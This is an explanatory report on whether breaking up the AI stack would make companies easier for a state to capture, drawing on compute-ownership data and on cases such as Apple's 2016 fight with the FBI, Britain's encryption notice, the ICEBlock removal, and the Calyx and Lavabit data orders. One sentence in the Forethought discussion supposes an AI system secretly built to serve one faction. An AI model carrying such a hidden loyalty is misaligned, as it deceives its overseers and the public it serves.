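# Whether a fragmented AI industry is easier for a state to capture than integrated giants

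## The two arguments and the terms they need

Some companies design AI chips, some run the cloud data centres that house them, some train AI models there, and some build the products that people use. These layers make up the AI stack. An integrated company owns several layers, while other companies own one and buy or rent the rest. Governments can use antitrust law to keep the layers under separate ownership, and the usual arguments for doing so concern prices and innovation.

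Separation would also change how much power a government has over the industry, but people disagree about whether it would increase or reduce that power. Large integrated companies have the lawyers, revenue and public standing to refuse a government's demands, so a breakup might leave nobody strong enough to refuse. The government could then reunite the separate companies under its own direction, a process called re-aggregation. The opposing argument is that giants are few and want a great deal from the state, and that a government that wins over one of them gets a whole stack.

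### How a state captures a company

In this report, "state capture" of a company means that a state gains effective control over what a private company builds, hands over, withholds or refuses, whether or not the state owns it. (Political scientists often use the term for the reverse, companies controlling the state.) The definition covers both justified and unjustified control, and a company that can resist an unjust order can usually resist a just one too.

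A state can capture a company through command, contract or ownership. Command means ordering the company to do or stop doing something under a law, a regulation or a court order. Contract means making the state's business with the company conditional on the company's behaviour. Ownership means taking shares, or a special "golden share" that carries a veto.

All three were current issues in the United States in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control (Fortune, 2026). In March, Axios warned in its *AI+ Government* newsletter that a move by the Pentagon could lead to a "contract-by-contract approach" to governing AI. On ownership, R Street, a free-market think tank that opposes all government stakes in companies, counts a dozen companies in which the Trump administration took equity or golden shares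 within a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel. The administration used its U.S. Steel share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Senior officials have also reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about giving the federal government a share of the companies or their profits.

Each route is easier when the state has a lever, meaning anything a company needs from the state that the state can withhold or threaten to withhold, such as a licence, a contract or a merger approval.

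### Giants can afford to refuse

The argument for giants starts with how little of their revenue comes from the state. In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Foster and Arnold (2020) asked how breaking up the big technology companies would affect the Pentagon's access to AI. By the figures they collected for 2016, defence contracts brought in less than 1% of sales at Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and nothing at Google or Facebook. Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, made 70% of its 2017 sales to the federal government. A company that dependent on one customer builds what the customer asks for, but a company like Apple would lose little revenue if the government stopped buying, so it can much more easily refuse a demand, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock an iPhone.

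A breakup could move AI companies towards Lockheed's position. Foster and Arnold think it could produce "niche" firms that depend largely on defence work, as Palantir and Kratos already did, with 50% and 60% of their revenue respectively coming from government contracts. The Pentagon could dictate what such firms develop, which is attractive to it but is also the danger for anyone worried about state capture. Smaller firms would also have less business abroad to fall back on.

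They are not very sure of their argument. They offer a framework for further research and decline to answer their own questions. They also point out that breaking up a giant may leave companies that are still very large. In 2018, Amazon's cloud division alone had revenues similar to those of the entire arms manufacturer Raytheon. If a breakup left companies of that size, the Pentagon might gain little leverage.

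Critics of concentration concede part of the argument. Tech Policy Press' *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* lists as one harm of a consolidated industry that powerful incumbents can better "shape, block, or fight regulations". Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a later CSET paper that favours more competition, notes that defence officials complain that consolidation among their suppliers weakens their negotiating position. The Pentagon had helped to bring about that consolidation. In 1993, with budgets falling, its deputy secretary called on defence companies to merge, and twelve major ones became four. By 2016 the department was objecting to further mergers among the largest companies. But this is evidence about prices and terms, and a contractor can negotiate hard over those without ever refusing to build what the state orders.

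### Giants are few and easy to co-opt

The opposing argument begins with a government's limited attention. A president or minister can work closely with the heads of three companies, but hardly with the heads of fifty. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forethought, a research organisation, expects AGI developers to work closely with the US government however many there are, but because the government's capacity is finite, fewer projects would mean tighter integration with each. A single project would also leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose abuses, such as an AI system secretly built to serve one faction. Designers could write checks and balances into a single project, but those would be policies, which are easier to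 abandon than competitive pressure.

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and the conclusion very uncertain, and it thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The note compares one project with several, so it supports the worry about a single champion but doesn't show whether five giants are easier to capture than fifty small firms. Several of the projects Forethought would like to keep apart could also belong to integrated giants.

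A state also has more ways to influence a large company. A giant wants approval for its mergers, permits for its data centres, export licences and, above all, relief from antitrust enforcement. Foster and Arnold give examples of governments granting such relief. During the Second World War, the US Justice Department dismissed or postponed antitrust actions against Standard Oil, DuPont, General Electric and others. When the Suez crisis threatened Europe's oil supplies, the Eisenhower administration halted its investigations of Western oil companies, and the president promised to pardon any oil executive whom prosecutors pursued. Governments acted because they needed the companies, so these episodes can be read as evidence of the giants' strength. But they also show that a government can bargain with antitrust relief, which a small company has little use for.

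A government that controls an integrated company has its chips, data centres, models and customers together, and deals with a single chief executive. If these have separate owners, the government must get consent from several of them, and any owner may object or talk to the press.

### Many companies, or separate layers

The term "fragmented", used loosely in both arguments, covers two arrangements. Horizontal fragmentation means that many companies compete within one layer, while vertical separation means that different layers have different owners. An industry can have either without the other. For example, a fully separated stack can still contain a near-monopoly within a layer.

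*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an extreme case in which five companies each handle one stage of AI production and have no competitors. One makes all the graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing), one writes operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models, and one adapts the models to particular uses. AI Impacts prefers this arrangement because any of the five could slow down a dangerous technology, and the other four couldn't switch to a competitor. The piece is a short argument without data, and it discusses cautious companies restraining reckless ones but not the role of states.

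Its logic carries over to them, with a complication. If a government wants a new military model and needs all five companies to build it, each company has something close to a veto. But if the government wants to keep AI away from a foreign country or a domestic critic, it needs only one of the five, whichever is easiest to pressure. A company that many others depend on is a chokepoint, and that position lets it obstruct the first demand but also lets the government use it to enforce the second.

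### The industry at the end of 2026

The real industry mixes these arrangements. Google comes closest to full integration. It designs its own AI chips, runs one of the largest clouds, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its search engine and Android. Corrigan judges that other firms therefore have little leverage over Google, and that Anthropic is much more exposed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

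Nvidia dominates the chip layer. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that chips Google designed itself make up around three quarters of Google's computing capacity, while the other big cloud owners all rely mainly on Nvidia. A government that controlled Nvidia's sales would have leverage over nearly every large AI company, though less over Google.

The leading model developers differ sharply in how much they own. The table combines estimates of computing use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

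| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025, in thousands of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Main owners of the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 (606–1,638) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615 (551–700) | SpaceX |

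OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, probably used more computing power than any other developer and owned very little of it. It is still signing leases. In November 2026 it agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity over six years from TensorWave, a cloud company that uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, puts OpenAI's projected spending on computing by 2030 at US$750 billion.

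Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing shows how complicated such separation can be. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay three cloud companies whether or not it uses their capacity. Google will receive at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. All three suppliers are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic has deals for up to $120.5 billion more with SpaceX, itself a large government contractor. A government that couldn't sway Anthropic directly might therefore put pressure on its suppliers. Anthropic has some protection against that because its software spreads work across four families of chips in several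 clouds, and it has begun leasing data centres of its own.

Renting hasn't kept Anthropic small either. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about half of Google's average quarterly revenue in 2016, the year of Foster and Arnold's figures. Vertical separation doesn't necessarily produce the dependent niche firms they had in mind. A forced breakup also looks unlikely for now. Axios took the Justice Department's March 2026 settlement with Ticketmaster as a sign that the administration has little interest in breakups.

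### Three questions to put to every case

No government has broken up an AI industry and then tried to capture the resulting companies, so the evidence has to come from other confrontations between states and companies. These differ in so many ways that just counting which side gave in would be misleading. Three questions make them easier to compare.

A one-is-enough demand from the state, such as a request for a military AI model, succeeds once any capable company complies. An all-must-comply demand, such as keeping a scandal out of the news, fails if even one company refuses. With a single supplier, the two demands are the same. As the number of suppliers grows, the first quickly becomes more likely to succeed and the second less likely.

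Suppose a single giant has an 80% chance of refusing a certain state demand and a 20% chance of complying. If five companies replace it, each equally likely to refuse and each deciding independently, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while the chance that all five comply is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the smaller companies are also weaker and refuse only half the time, the state succeeds 97% of the time when it needs just one company to comply, and 3% of the time when it needs all five.

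The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that companies act independently is shaky. Punishing one company may frighten the others into complying, and one company's victory in court may protect them all. Still, the calculations show why the first kind of demand depends so much on substitution, which means the state getting from a second supplier what the first refused. After its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, Fortune reported.

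A state's leverage over a company depends on what the company needs from it, and size is a poor guide to that. Lockheed Martin is a giant and sells most of its output to one government. A small company with private customers, no licence to lose and no merger pending may leave the state with very little to threaten it with.

A company that refuses a government's demand can sue, if it has the money and a court is willing to rule against the government. It can publicise the demand, if the law lets it speak and the public cares. It can also leave the market. A multinational that leaves may lose only that country's business, but a company with all its customers and equipment there would have to close.

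## Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI in 2016

Apple's fight with the FBI is the usual example of a giant refusing a state. The dispute began after Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people and injured 22 in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Both died in a shootout with police a few hours later. They had destroyed their personal phones, but the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer, San Bernardino County, had issued to him. The phone had a four-digit passcode and would erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

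Apple was willing to give the FBI some help, and in early January it discussed four ways of reaching the data with the agency. One of the more promising relied on the phone backing itself up to iCloud, Apple's online storage, where Apple could read the contents. But the county, at the FBI's request, had already reset the password to Farook's iCloud account, and the phone couldn't make a new backup until somebody entered the new password on it. The National Security Agency couldn't get into the phone either.

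### What the court ordered

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's operating system. She did so at the government's request and, as The IP Law Blog noted, without first hearing from Apple. The software had to switch off the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand, and add no delay of its own between guesses. The phone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a code, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 combinations in under 15 minutes.

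The FBI couldn't write this software because an iPhone only runs system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The FBI needed help from only one company, but Apple seemed to be the only one that could provide it. The order let Apple restrict the software to Farook's phone, and the Justice Department later said Apple could keep the software on its premises and destroy it afterwards.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court had held, in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, that courts could use the act to make a telephone company give reasonable technical help with recording the numbers a suspect dialled. The Justice Department argued that it was asking Apple for the same kind of help. In its motion to compel, excerpted alongside Apple's reply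 in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), the department accused the company of designing and marketing its phones "to allow technology, rather than the law, to control access to data". This was a strong case for the government to bring, because a court had authorised the search, the phone's user was a dead mass murderer, and the county, which owned the phone, had agreed.

### Apple's arguments and its allies

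Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter to customers on the day of the order, and on 25 February Apple asked the court to cancel the order. Its main statutory argument was that Congress had chosen not to give the government the power to compel this kind of help. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers and makers of their equipment, but not information services, to build in a means of wiretapping. Apple argued that a court couldn't use a general law from 1789 to fill a gap that Congress had left on purpose.

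Apple also argued that the 1977 case was different because New York Telephone already recorded dialled numbers in the ordinary course of business, whereas Apple would have to create something that didn't exist and that it considered too dangerous to build. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That is a trivial burden for a company of its size, so its argument depended on counting the risk to other customers as part of the burden. The government said it wanted access to just one phone. Apple replied that the Manhattan district attorney alone had 155 to 160 devices waiting to be unlocked, and that officials in Sacramento had more than 100. Business Insider's *Apple files motion to vacate FBI's request* reported that James Comey, the FBI's director, conceded to Congress that a ruling would be instructive for other courts.

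Apple's constitutional arguments were more novel. Courts have treated computer code as speech, and Apple argued that forcing it to write code it objected to was compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. It also argued that conscripting a company with so little connection to the crime violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

Much of the industry filed briefs in Apple's support in early March. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon joined eleven other companies in one brief, and Twitter, Airbnb, eBay, Reddit and thirteen more signed another. Intel and AT&T wrote their own. Several signatories, such as Evernote and the messaging company Wickr, were tiny compared with Apple. Signing a brief took little money or risk, though, and Apple paid for the case and faced the political attacks.

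James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, was meanwhile considering a government request under the same law for Apple's help with an iPhone 5s in a drug case. According to prosecutors, Apple had complied with at least 70 earlier orders to extract data from phones. This time it objected, after Orenstein asked for its view before deciding. On 29 February he refused the request and wrote that the government's reading of the act would produce "impermissibly absurd results".

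### The FBI finds another way in

Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. The day before a hearing scheduled for 22 March, the government asked for a delay because a third party had shown it a possible way into the phone. On 28 March it announced that the FBI had the data and withdrew the case. A few weeks later it dropped its appeal in Brooklyn because someone had supplied the passcode for the phone in that case.

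As a result, no appeals court has decided whether courts can use the All Writs Act to force a company to write software that defeats its own security. A magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so Orenstein's opinion is persuasive at best, and a future government could try again with another phone.

The government also got the access it wanted to this phone, which reportedly held only information about Farook's work. Comey indicated that the FBI had paid more than $1.3 million for that access, and the supplier was reportedly Azimuth Security, a small Australian hacking firm. By 2020 at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought tools for opening locked phones, mostly from two specialist companies, Cellebrite and Grayshift. These companies sell largely to the police, so they resemble the dependent niche suppliers that Foster and Arnold feared a breakup of the giants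 would create.

Apple's refusal kept the FBI from obtaining a general-purpose tool with Apple's signature on it, or a precedent for demanding one. But the FBI still got into Farook's phone with another party's help. When a state needs only one firm to comply, a giant's refusal is worth less if small firms can meet the demand by another route.

### Why a giant might resist

Before 2016, most legal scholars who wrote about surveillance thought giant companies were easy for the state to co-opt. In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had worked in the Justice Department, argued that this view was incomplete. He used the term "surveillance intermediaries" for the large companies that stand between the government and people's data, such as Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and argued that they have both the incentives and the means to constrain the state.

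Some of the incentives are financial. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data American companies were passing to it. Foreign customers noticed, and estimates of the resulting losses to American cloud companies ranged from $21.5 billion to $180 billion. Refusing government demands became a way to win customers back. Rozenshtein also thinks ideology matters, since many people in these companies distrust surveillance.

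Rozenshtein groups the companies' methods under three headings. "Proceduralism and litigiousness" means ending voluntary cooperation, insisting on the correct legal paperwork, handing over the minimum and going to court when possible. Apple objected to or challenged at least 11 orders under the All Writs Act in 2015 and 2016. "Technological unilateralism" means designing products to make surveillance harder. Apple began mixing the user's passcode into the phone's encryption in the 2014 version of its operating system, so it could no longer extract the data even with a warrant. "Policy mobilization" means rallying the public and legislators, as Cook's letter did. Almost half of Americans took Apple's side against the FBI in a terrorism case, which Rozenshtein thinks a telephone company could never have achieved after 9/11 or during the Cold War.

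A public fight with a large company also has an indirect effect, because it draws in Congress and the courts. It can also set executive officials responsible for trade or diplomacy, who worry about American exports, against the police and intelligence agencies. A lone user who objected to a search would attract none of this attention.

Rozenshtein thinks companies strengthen democratic control of surveillance when they provoke a public debate. But he also thinks that when they change a product so that even a lawful search becomes impossible, they are privately making a decision that belongs to the public.

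### Why a giant might cooperate

*Corporate Avatars and the Erosion of the Populist Fourth Amendment* (Cover, 2015) set out the opposing view a year before the Apple case. American courts generally hold that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, which leaves the company to object on their behalf. The law professor Avidan Cover called such companies "corporate avatars" and argued that they do a poor job of protecting their users. He found from government and company reports that they had rarely challenged requests for users' data.

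Cover's explanation is largely about how the government can influence technology companies. They sell to the government, and at least 42,000 federal employees and contractors were using Google's email. Federal agencies also regulate them, including on privacy. And cooperation is legally safe. In 2008 Congress gave telecommunications companies retroactive immunity for helping with warrantless surveillance, partly to encourage future cooperation. Cover knew about the backlash after Snowden but doubted that it would change companies' behaviour for long. Apple's refusal is evidence against that view.

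Cover also writes that larger companies appear less likely than smaller ones to challenge the government. He cites a remark in a newspaper article that small firms have fewer government customers and less reason not to "rock the boat". This is close to the argument that giants are easier to co-opt, but a single remark is thin evidence, and the same footnote cites another article that suggests the reverse, that small firms comply more because they don't know the law and can't afford to litigate.

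*Cooperation or Resistance?*, a 2018 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that technology companies both cooperate with the government and resist it, and asks what determines which they do. In the first half of 2017 Facebook received 32,716 requests from American law enforcement, Google 16,823 and Twitter 2,111, and each handed over at least some data in about 80% of cases. Refusals are the exception, and companies choose when to make them. In January 2006 Google refused a Justice Department subpoena for millions of search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Days later it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it had fought the subpoena to protect its reputation. Google eventually handed over some of the records.

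Technical convenience also affects which legal rules a company will fight for. Microsoft went to court in 2013 to avoid giving prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland. It could ask for a rule based on where data is stored because it keeps each customer's data near the customer. Google and Facebook spread their data around the world and would have struggled to obey the same rule. Microsoft won on appeal, but Congress changed the law in 2018 before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

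Most requests for user data are routine. In *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, Fang (2024) conducted 47 interviews with company staff, investigators and prosecutors, and found that employees who handle search warrants mainly want to process them quickly, and care less about helping or resisting the police. Police often describe the data they want in vague or outdated terms, so staff guess, and sometimes hand over more than the warrant covers. A company can contest one order in court while processing thousands of others this way.

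Rozenshtein and his critics agree that companies follow their incentives, but disagree about which incentives will dominate. Eichensehr (2019) warned in *Digital Switzerlands* that companies which had moved from colluding with governments to opposing them "could easily switch back". Apple's later record gives some idea of when that happens.

### Britain's secret order

In 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of what a user keeps in iCloud, including backups, with keys stored only on the user's devices. Apple can't read this data, so it can't hand it over. In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain a means of access. CADE Project's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data* explains that a notice doesn't authorise anyone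 to read a particular account; the authorities need a separate warrant for that. Computer Weekly reported that a later court filing showed Apple's notice covered iCloud users worldwide.

Apple could have built the access or stopped offering the feature in Britain. It withdrew the feature, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group (EFF, 2025). In March it challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The American government sided with Apple, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Home Office then issued a second notice, reportedly limited to customers in Britain, and Apple challenged that notice in a new complaint in July 2026, according to CyberInsider.

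For almost two years the British government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected that position and stated that Apple had received one (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). Whether the notice is lawful remains undecided. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027 and that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November.

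Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will, and nothing public contradicts that. But new customers in Britain can no longer encrypt their backups in a way that prevents Apple from reading them. The British state can therefore obtain those backups from Apple with a warrant. That amounts to partial capture, though Apple has so far limited the effect to one country.

### The removal of ICEBlock

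ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Joshua Aaron released it in April 2025, and it drew more than 1.1 million users within six months, according to MediaPost's *ICEBlock Developer Sues Trump Admin Over Censorship*. From June, senior officials threatened to investigate and prosecute him. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so.

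AppleInsider reported that Apple told developers law enforcement had given it information about violations of its rules, and that Apple cited a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple did not publish an open letter or ask a court for protection. People who already had ICEBlock could keep using it, but Allyn (2025) noted that Aaron could no longer send them updates, so the app would gradually stop working properly.

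Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. Apple isn't a defendant, since the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. Aaron must show that officials coerced Apple, and Calvert (2026) expects the case to depend on what Bondi's side said to the company in private. The government has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple may have acted for its own reasons. Apple's quick compliance makes that argument harder to disprove, because a company that complies quickly leaves little evidence that it wanted to refuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-2026.

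A parallel lawsuit has gone further. Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE activity, and Facebook had disabled a group that tracked ICE in Chicago. The app's developer and the group's founder sued, and in April 2026 federal judge Jorge Alonso in Illinois issued an injunction against further coercion. He called officials' posts about the removals "thinly veiled threats", according to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*. The order doesn't require Apple or Facebook to restore anything, so that decision is now up to the companies, according to The Indiana Lawyer.

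### Concessions in China

Apple has yielded to the state more often in China. In 2017 it removed apps that let users get around the country's internet censorship, after regulators required such services to hold a licence. In February 2018 it moved mainland Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, and moved the encryption keys to China. Before then, Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to access those accounts. Apple said it had argued against the change and lost. In 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on the internet regulator's orders.

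The ICEBlock affair closely resembles an episode from October 2019, when protesters in Hong Kong were using an app called HKmap.live to see where the police were. A Chinese state newspaper attacked Apple for carrying the app, and Apple removed it within days, saying that people had used it to target officers.

### What differed between the cases

| Demand | Legal basis | Publicity | What Apple wanted from that government | Apple's response |
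| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, 2016 | Court order that Apple could contest | Full, from the first day | Support in a European tax dispute | Refused |
| Britain, from 2025 | Secret notice under a statute | No official confirmation until November 2026 | Access to a mid-sized market | Withdrew the feature, sued, built no backdoor |
| ICEBlock, 2025 | No law or court order cited | Removal public, discussions private | Tariff relief, an end to an antitrust suit | Complied within a day |
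| China, 2017–2024 | Statutes and regulators' orders | Results public, negotiations mostly private | Factories and about a fifth of its sales | Complied |

Apple was a giant each time, and larger in 2025 than in 2016, so size can't explain why it fought some demands and gave in to others. The legal strength of the demands doesn't explain it either, because Bondi's had the weakest legal footing in the table and succeeded fastest.

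Dependence on the state is a better explanation. In 2016 Apple needed Washington's help because the European Commission was investigating its tax arrangements in Ireland. The US Treasury sided with Apple and other American companies, and continued to do so after Apple defied the FBI, publishing a paper in August 2016 that attacked the Commission's approach. The Obama administration could have made this support conditional on Apple's unlocking the phone, but apparently never did. In 2025 the government had stronger ways to put pressure on Apple, and the president used them openly. In May Donald Trump threatened Apple with a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad. In August, as Apple raised its promised American investment to $600 billion, he said that companies like it would escape a planned tariff on chips. Bondi's department was also suing Apple for monopolising the smartphone market. There is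 no public evidence that anybody mentioned tariffs or the lawsuit when asking for ICEBlock's removal, and Apple may simply have believed officials who said the app endangered agents. But it had far more to lose from a quarrel than in 2016.

China has even more leverage over Apple, because Apple assembles most of its iPhones there. Google, a company of comparable size, moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor results. It could leave because it earned little and manufactured almost nothing there.

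Publicity helped Apple in 2016, but secrecy denied it that advantage in Britain. *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the company complained in September 2026 that secrecy prevented any meaningful public discussion. Secrecy also made it harder for Apple to draw on allies. More than thirty companies backed Apple openly in California, whereas the British tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

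### How much came from size

Apple was able to resist the FBI in 2016 in large part because of how it had designed the iPhone. Apple couldn't read the phone, so the FBI had to ask it to create new software, a demand that is far easier to contest in court than an order to hand over a file. Apple did hand over data it could read, which at the time included iCloud backups. Small organizations can use this kind of encryption too. Signal, a messaging service run by a small nonprofit, can't read its users' messages.

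Apple's business model also mattered. Apple earns most of its money from selling devices, so it can collect less data than an advertising company and present that to customers as a benefit. Cover argued that companies that depend on collecting personal information are in a weak position to object when a government wants some of it. But selling devices also makes Apple dependent on factories and exposed to tariffs, which gave Beijing and the Trump administration more to threaten than if Apple had sold only software.

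Apple's refusal in 2016 required independent courts, since the company needed a judge who might rule against the FBI. But such courts aren't sufficient, because they were just as open to Apple in October 2025 and it didn't use them. Two small app developers and the founder of a Facebook group did. Civil liberties organisations supplied lawyers to all three, which weakens the claim that only a giant can afford to challenge the state.

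The remaining advantages of size were considerable: money, public standing and the ability to absorb a loss. Apple hired Ted Olson, a former solicitor general, and Cook's letter became national news within hours. Few small companies could withdraw a product from a country the size of Britain with so little effect on their revenue. These resources allowed Apple to withstand the consequences of refusing, but they did not guarantee that it would choose to refuse.

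Apple's integration, as distinct from its size, both helped it resist the government and made it easier for the government to block an app. Apple designs the iPhone, writes its operating system and runs its app store. That control let it build strong encryption into the phone and meant the FBI couldn't get the signature it needed elsewhere. But American iPhone users have practically no way to install an app except through the App Store, so the government needed only Apple's agreement to cut ICEBlock off from new users. If several independent stores had served the iPhone, every store would have had to comply, and one refusal could have defeated the request. A handful of giants might not have included one that refused, however. In the same period, Google also removed similar apps from its store, and Facebook closed the Chicago group.

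## Calyx, Lavabit and Yahoo against secret data orders

When the FBI took Apple to court in 2016, Apple could respond with an open letter and the support of many allies. But many demands for data are secret, and the company that receives one can't tell its customers or its competitors. Three American companies of very different sizes fought such demands: Calyx, a small internet provider in New York; Lavabit, an email service with about 400,000 users; and Yahoo, a public company with revenue of $7.2 billion in 2008. Calyx, the smallest, held out longest and never handed over the data, which is evidence against the idea that only giants can refuse.

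### Calyx and the national security letter

In 2004 an FBI agent handed Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a national security letter demanding information about one of his subscribers. The Congressional Research Service (2015) describes such a letter as roughly comparable to an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency issues on its own authority. No judge has to approve the letter. It came with a gag order that forbade Calyx to tell anyone about it.

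Merrill knew a little about the subscriber and doubted that the investigation was legitimate. He went to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its New York affiliate. Jaffer (2015), one of his lawyers, recalls in *A Decade-Old Gag Order, Lifted* that Merrill wondered whether he was breaking the gag just by asking for advice. The lawyers didn't know either, because they had never seen a national security letter. Merrill sued and became the first person to challenge one, according to Hackett (2015) in *Here’s the Secret Order the FBI Slapped on an Internet Entrepreneur*.

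In 2004, a federal district court in New York struck down the entire statute behind the letters. Congress responded by giving recipients the right to challenge a letter in court, and because of that change an appeals court set the ruling aside in May 2006 (FindLaw, *Doe v. Gonzales*, 2006). The district court struck down the amended statute in 2007, and the appeals court upheld most of that decision in December 2008.

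The 2008 ruling made it much easier for a small company to contest a gag. The company could now force a judge to review the gag by sending a letter, where before it had to start a lawsuit. Georgetown Law's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) explains the "reciprocal notice" procedure that the court required. The recipient tells the government that it objects, perhaps within ten days, and the government then has a limited time to go to court and defend the gag. The government chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to NYCLU's *Obama Administration Will Not Ask Supreme Court To Take Up National Security*.

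The Intercept (2015) reported that Merrill kept refusing to hand over the records and the FBI eventually withdrew its demand. But the FBI kept the gag in place, so he continued to fight it. He couldn't identify himself as the recipient until 2010. In 2015 the White House announced that gags would end after three years or when the investigation closed, whichever came first, but this didn't apply to older letters. Engadget's *ISP wins 11-year battle to reveal warrantless FBI spying* (2015) notes that the FBI continued to silence Merrill even though its investigation had ended before 2010.

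Judge Victor Marrero lifted the rest of the gag in August 2015, and his decision took effect on 30 November. Merrill could then reveal what the FBI thought it could demand without a judge's approval. According to Manes, this included people's phone locations and online purchase records. Congress had meanwhile changed the rules on gags again. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* explains that the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 adjusted how courts review gags and let recipients publish how far they had been required to comply.

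Few small companies could have paid for eleven years of litigation against the Justice Department. Merrill didn't have to, because the ACLU and later a clinic at Yale Law School represented him. Donated legal help can therefore let a company without a giant's revenue fight a long case, if it finds the right lawyers. But there isn't enough donated help for every case, as the FBI issued 143,074 national security letters between 2003 and 2005 alone. Jaffer had already been litigating to find out how the FBI used the letters, and Merrill brought the ACLU a case that could change the law for every recipient. A company with a more routine complaint would probably have found it harder to get free help.

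Merrill also had an advantage over Lavabit and Yahoo because no judge ever ordered him to hand over the records. Calyx was defunct by the time the gag ended.

### Lavabit's encryption keys

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, an email service that attracted customers by encrypting their stored messages. On 28 June 2013 the government obtained a pen/trap order targeting one of those customers. Such an order lets investigators record who is communicating with a person and when, but not what they write. The Fourth Circuit's later appeal ruling, *In Re* (2014), describes in detail what followed. The judges kept the target's name under seal, but in 2016 Levison confirmed that it was Edward Snowden.

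Levison said in an interview, quoted in emptywheel's *The Known Details on the Lavabit Demand*, that he gave investigators unencrypted data whenever a court had ordered it. In July he let the FBI install its device. But Lavabit also encrypted the traffic between its servers and its users, so the device couldn't pick out the target's data. The FBI wanted Lavabit's private keys to decrypt the traffic. Lavabit used five pairs of keys for all its customers, and anyone who held the private ones could read everybody's messages in transit.

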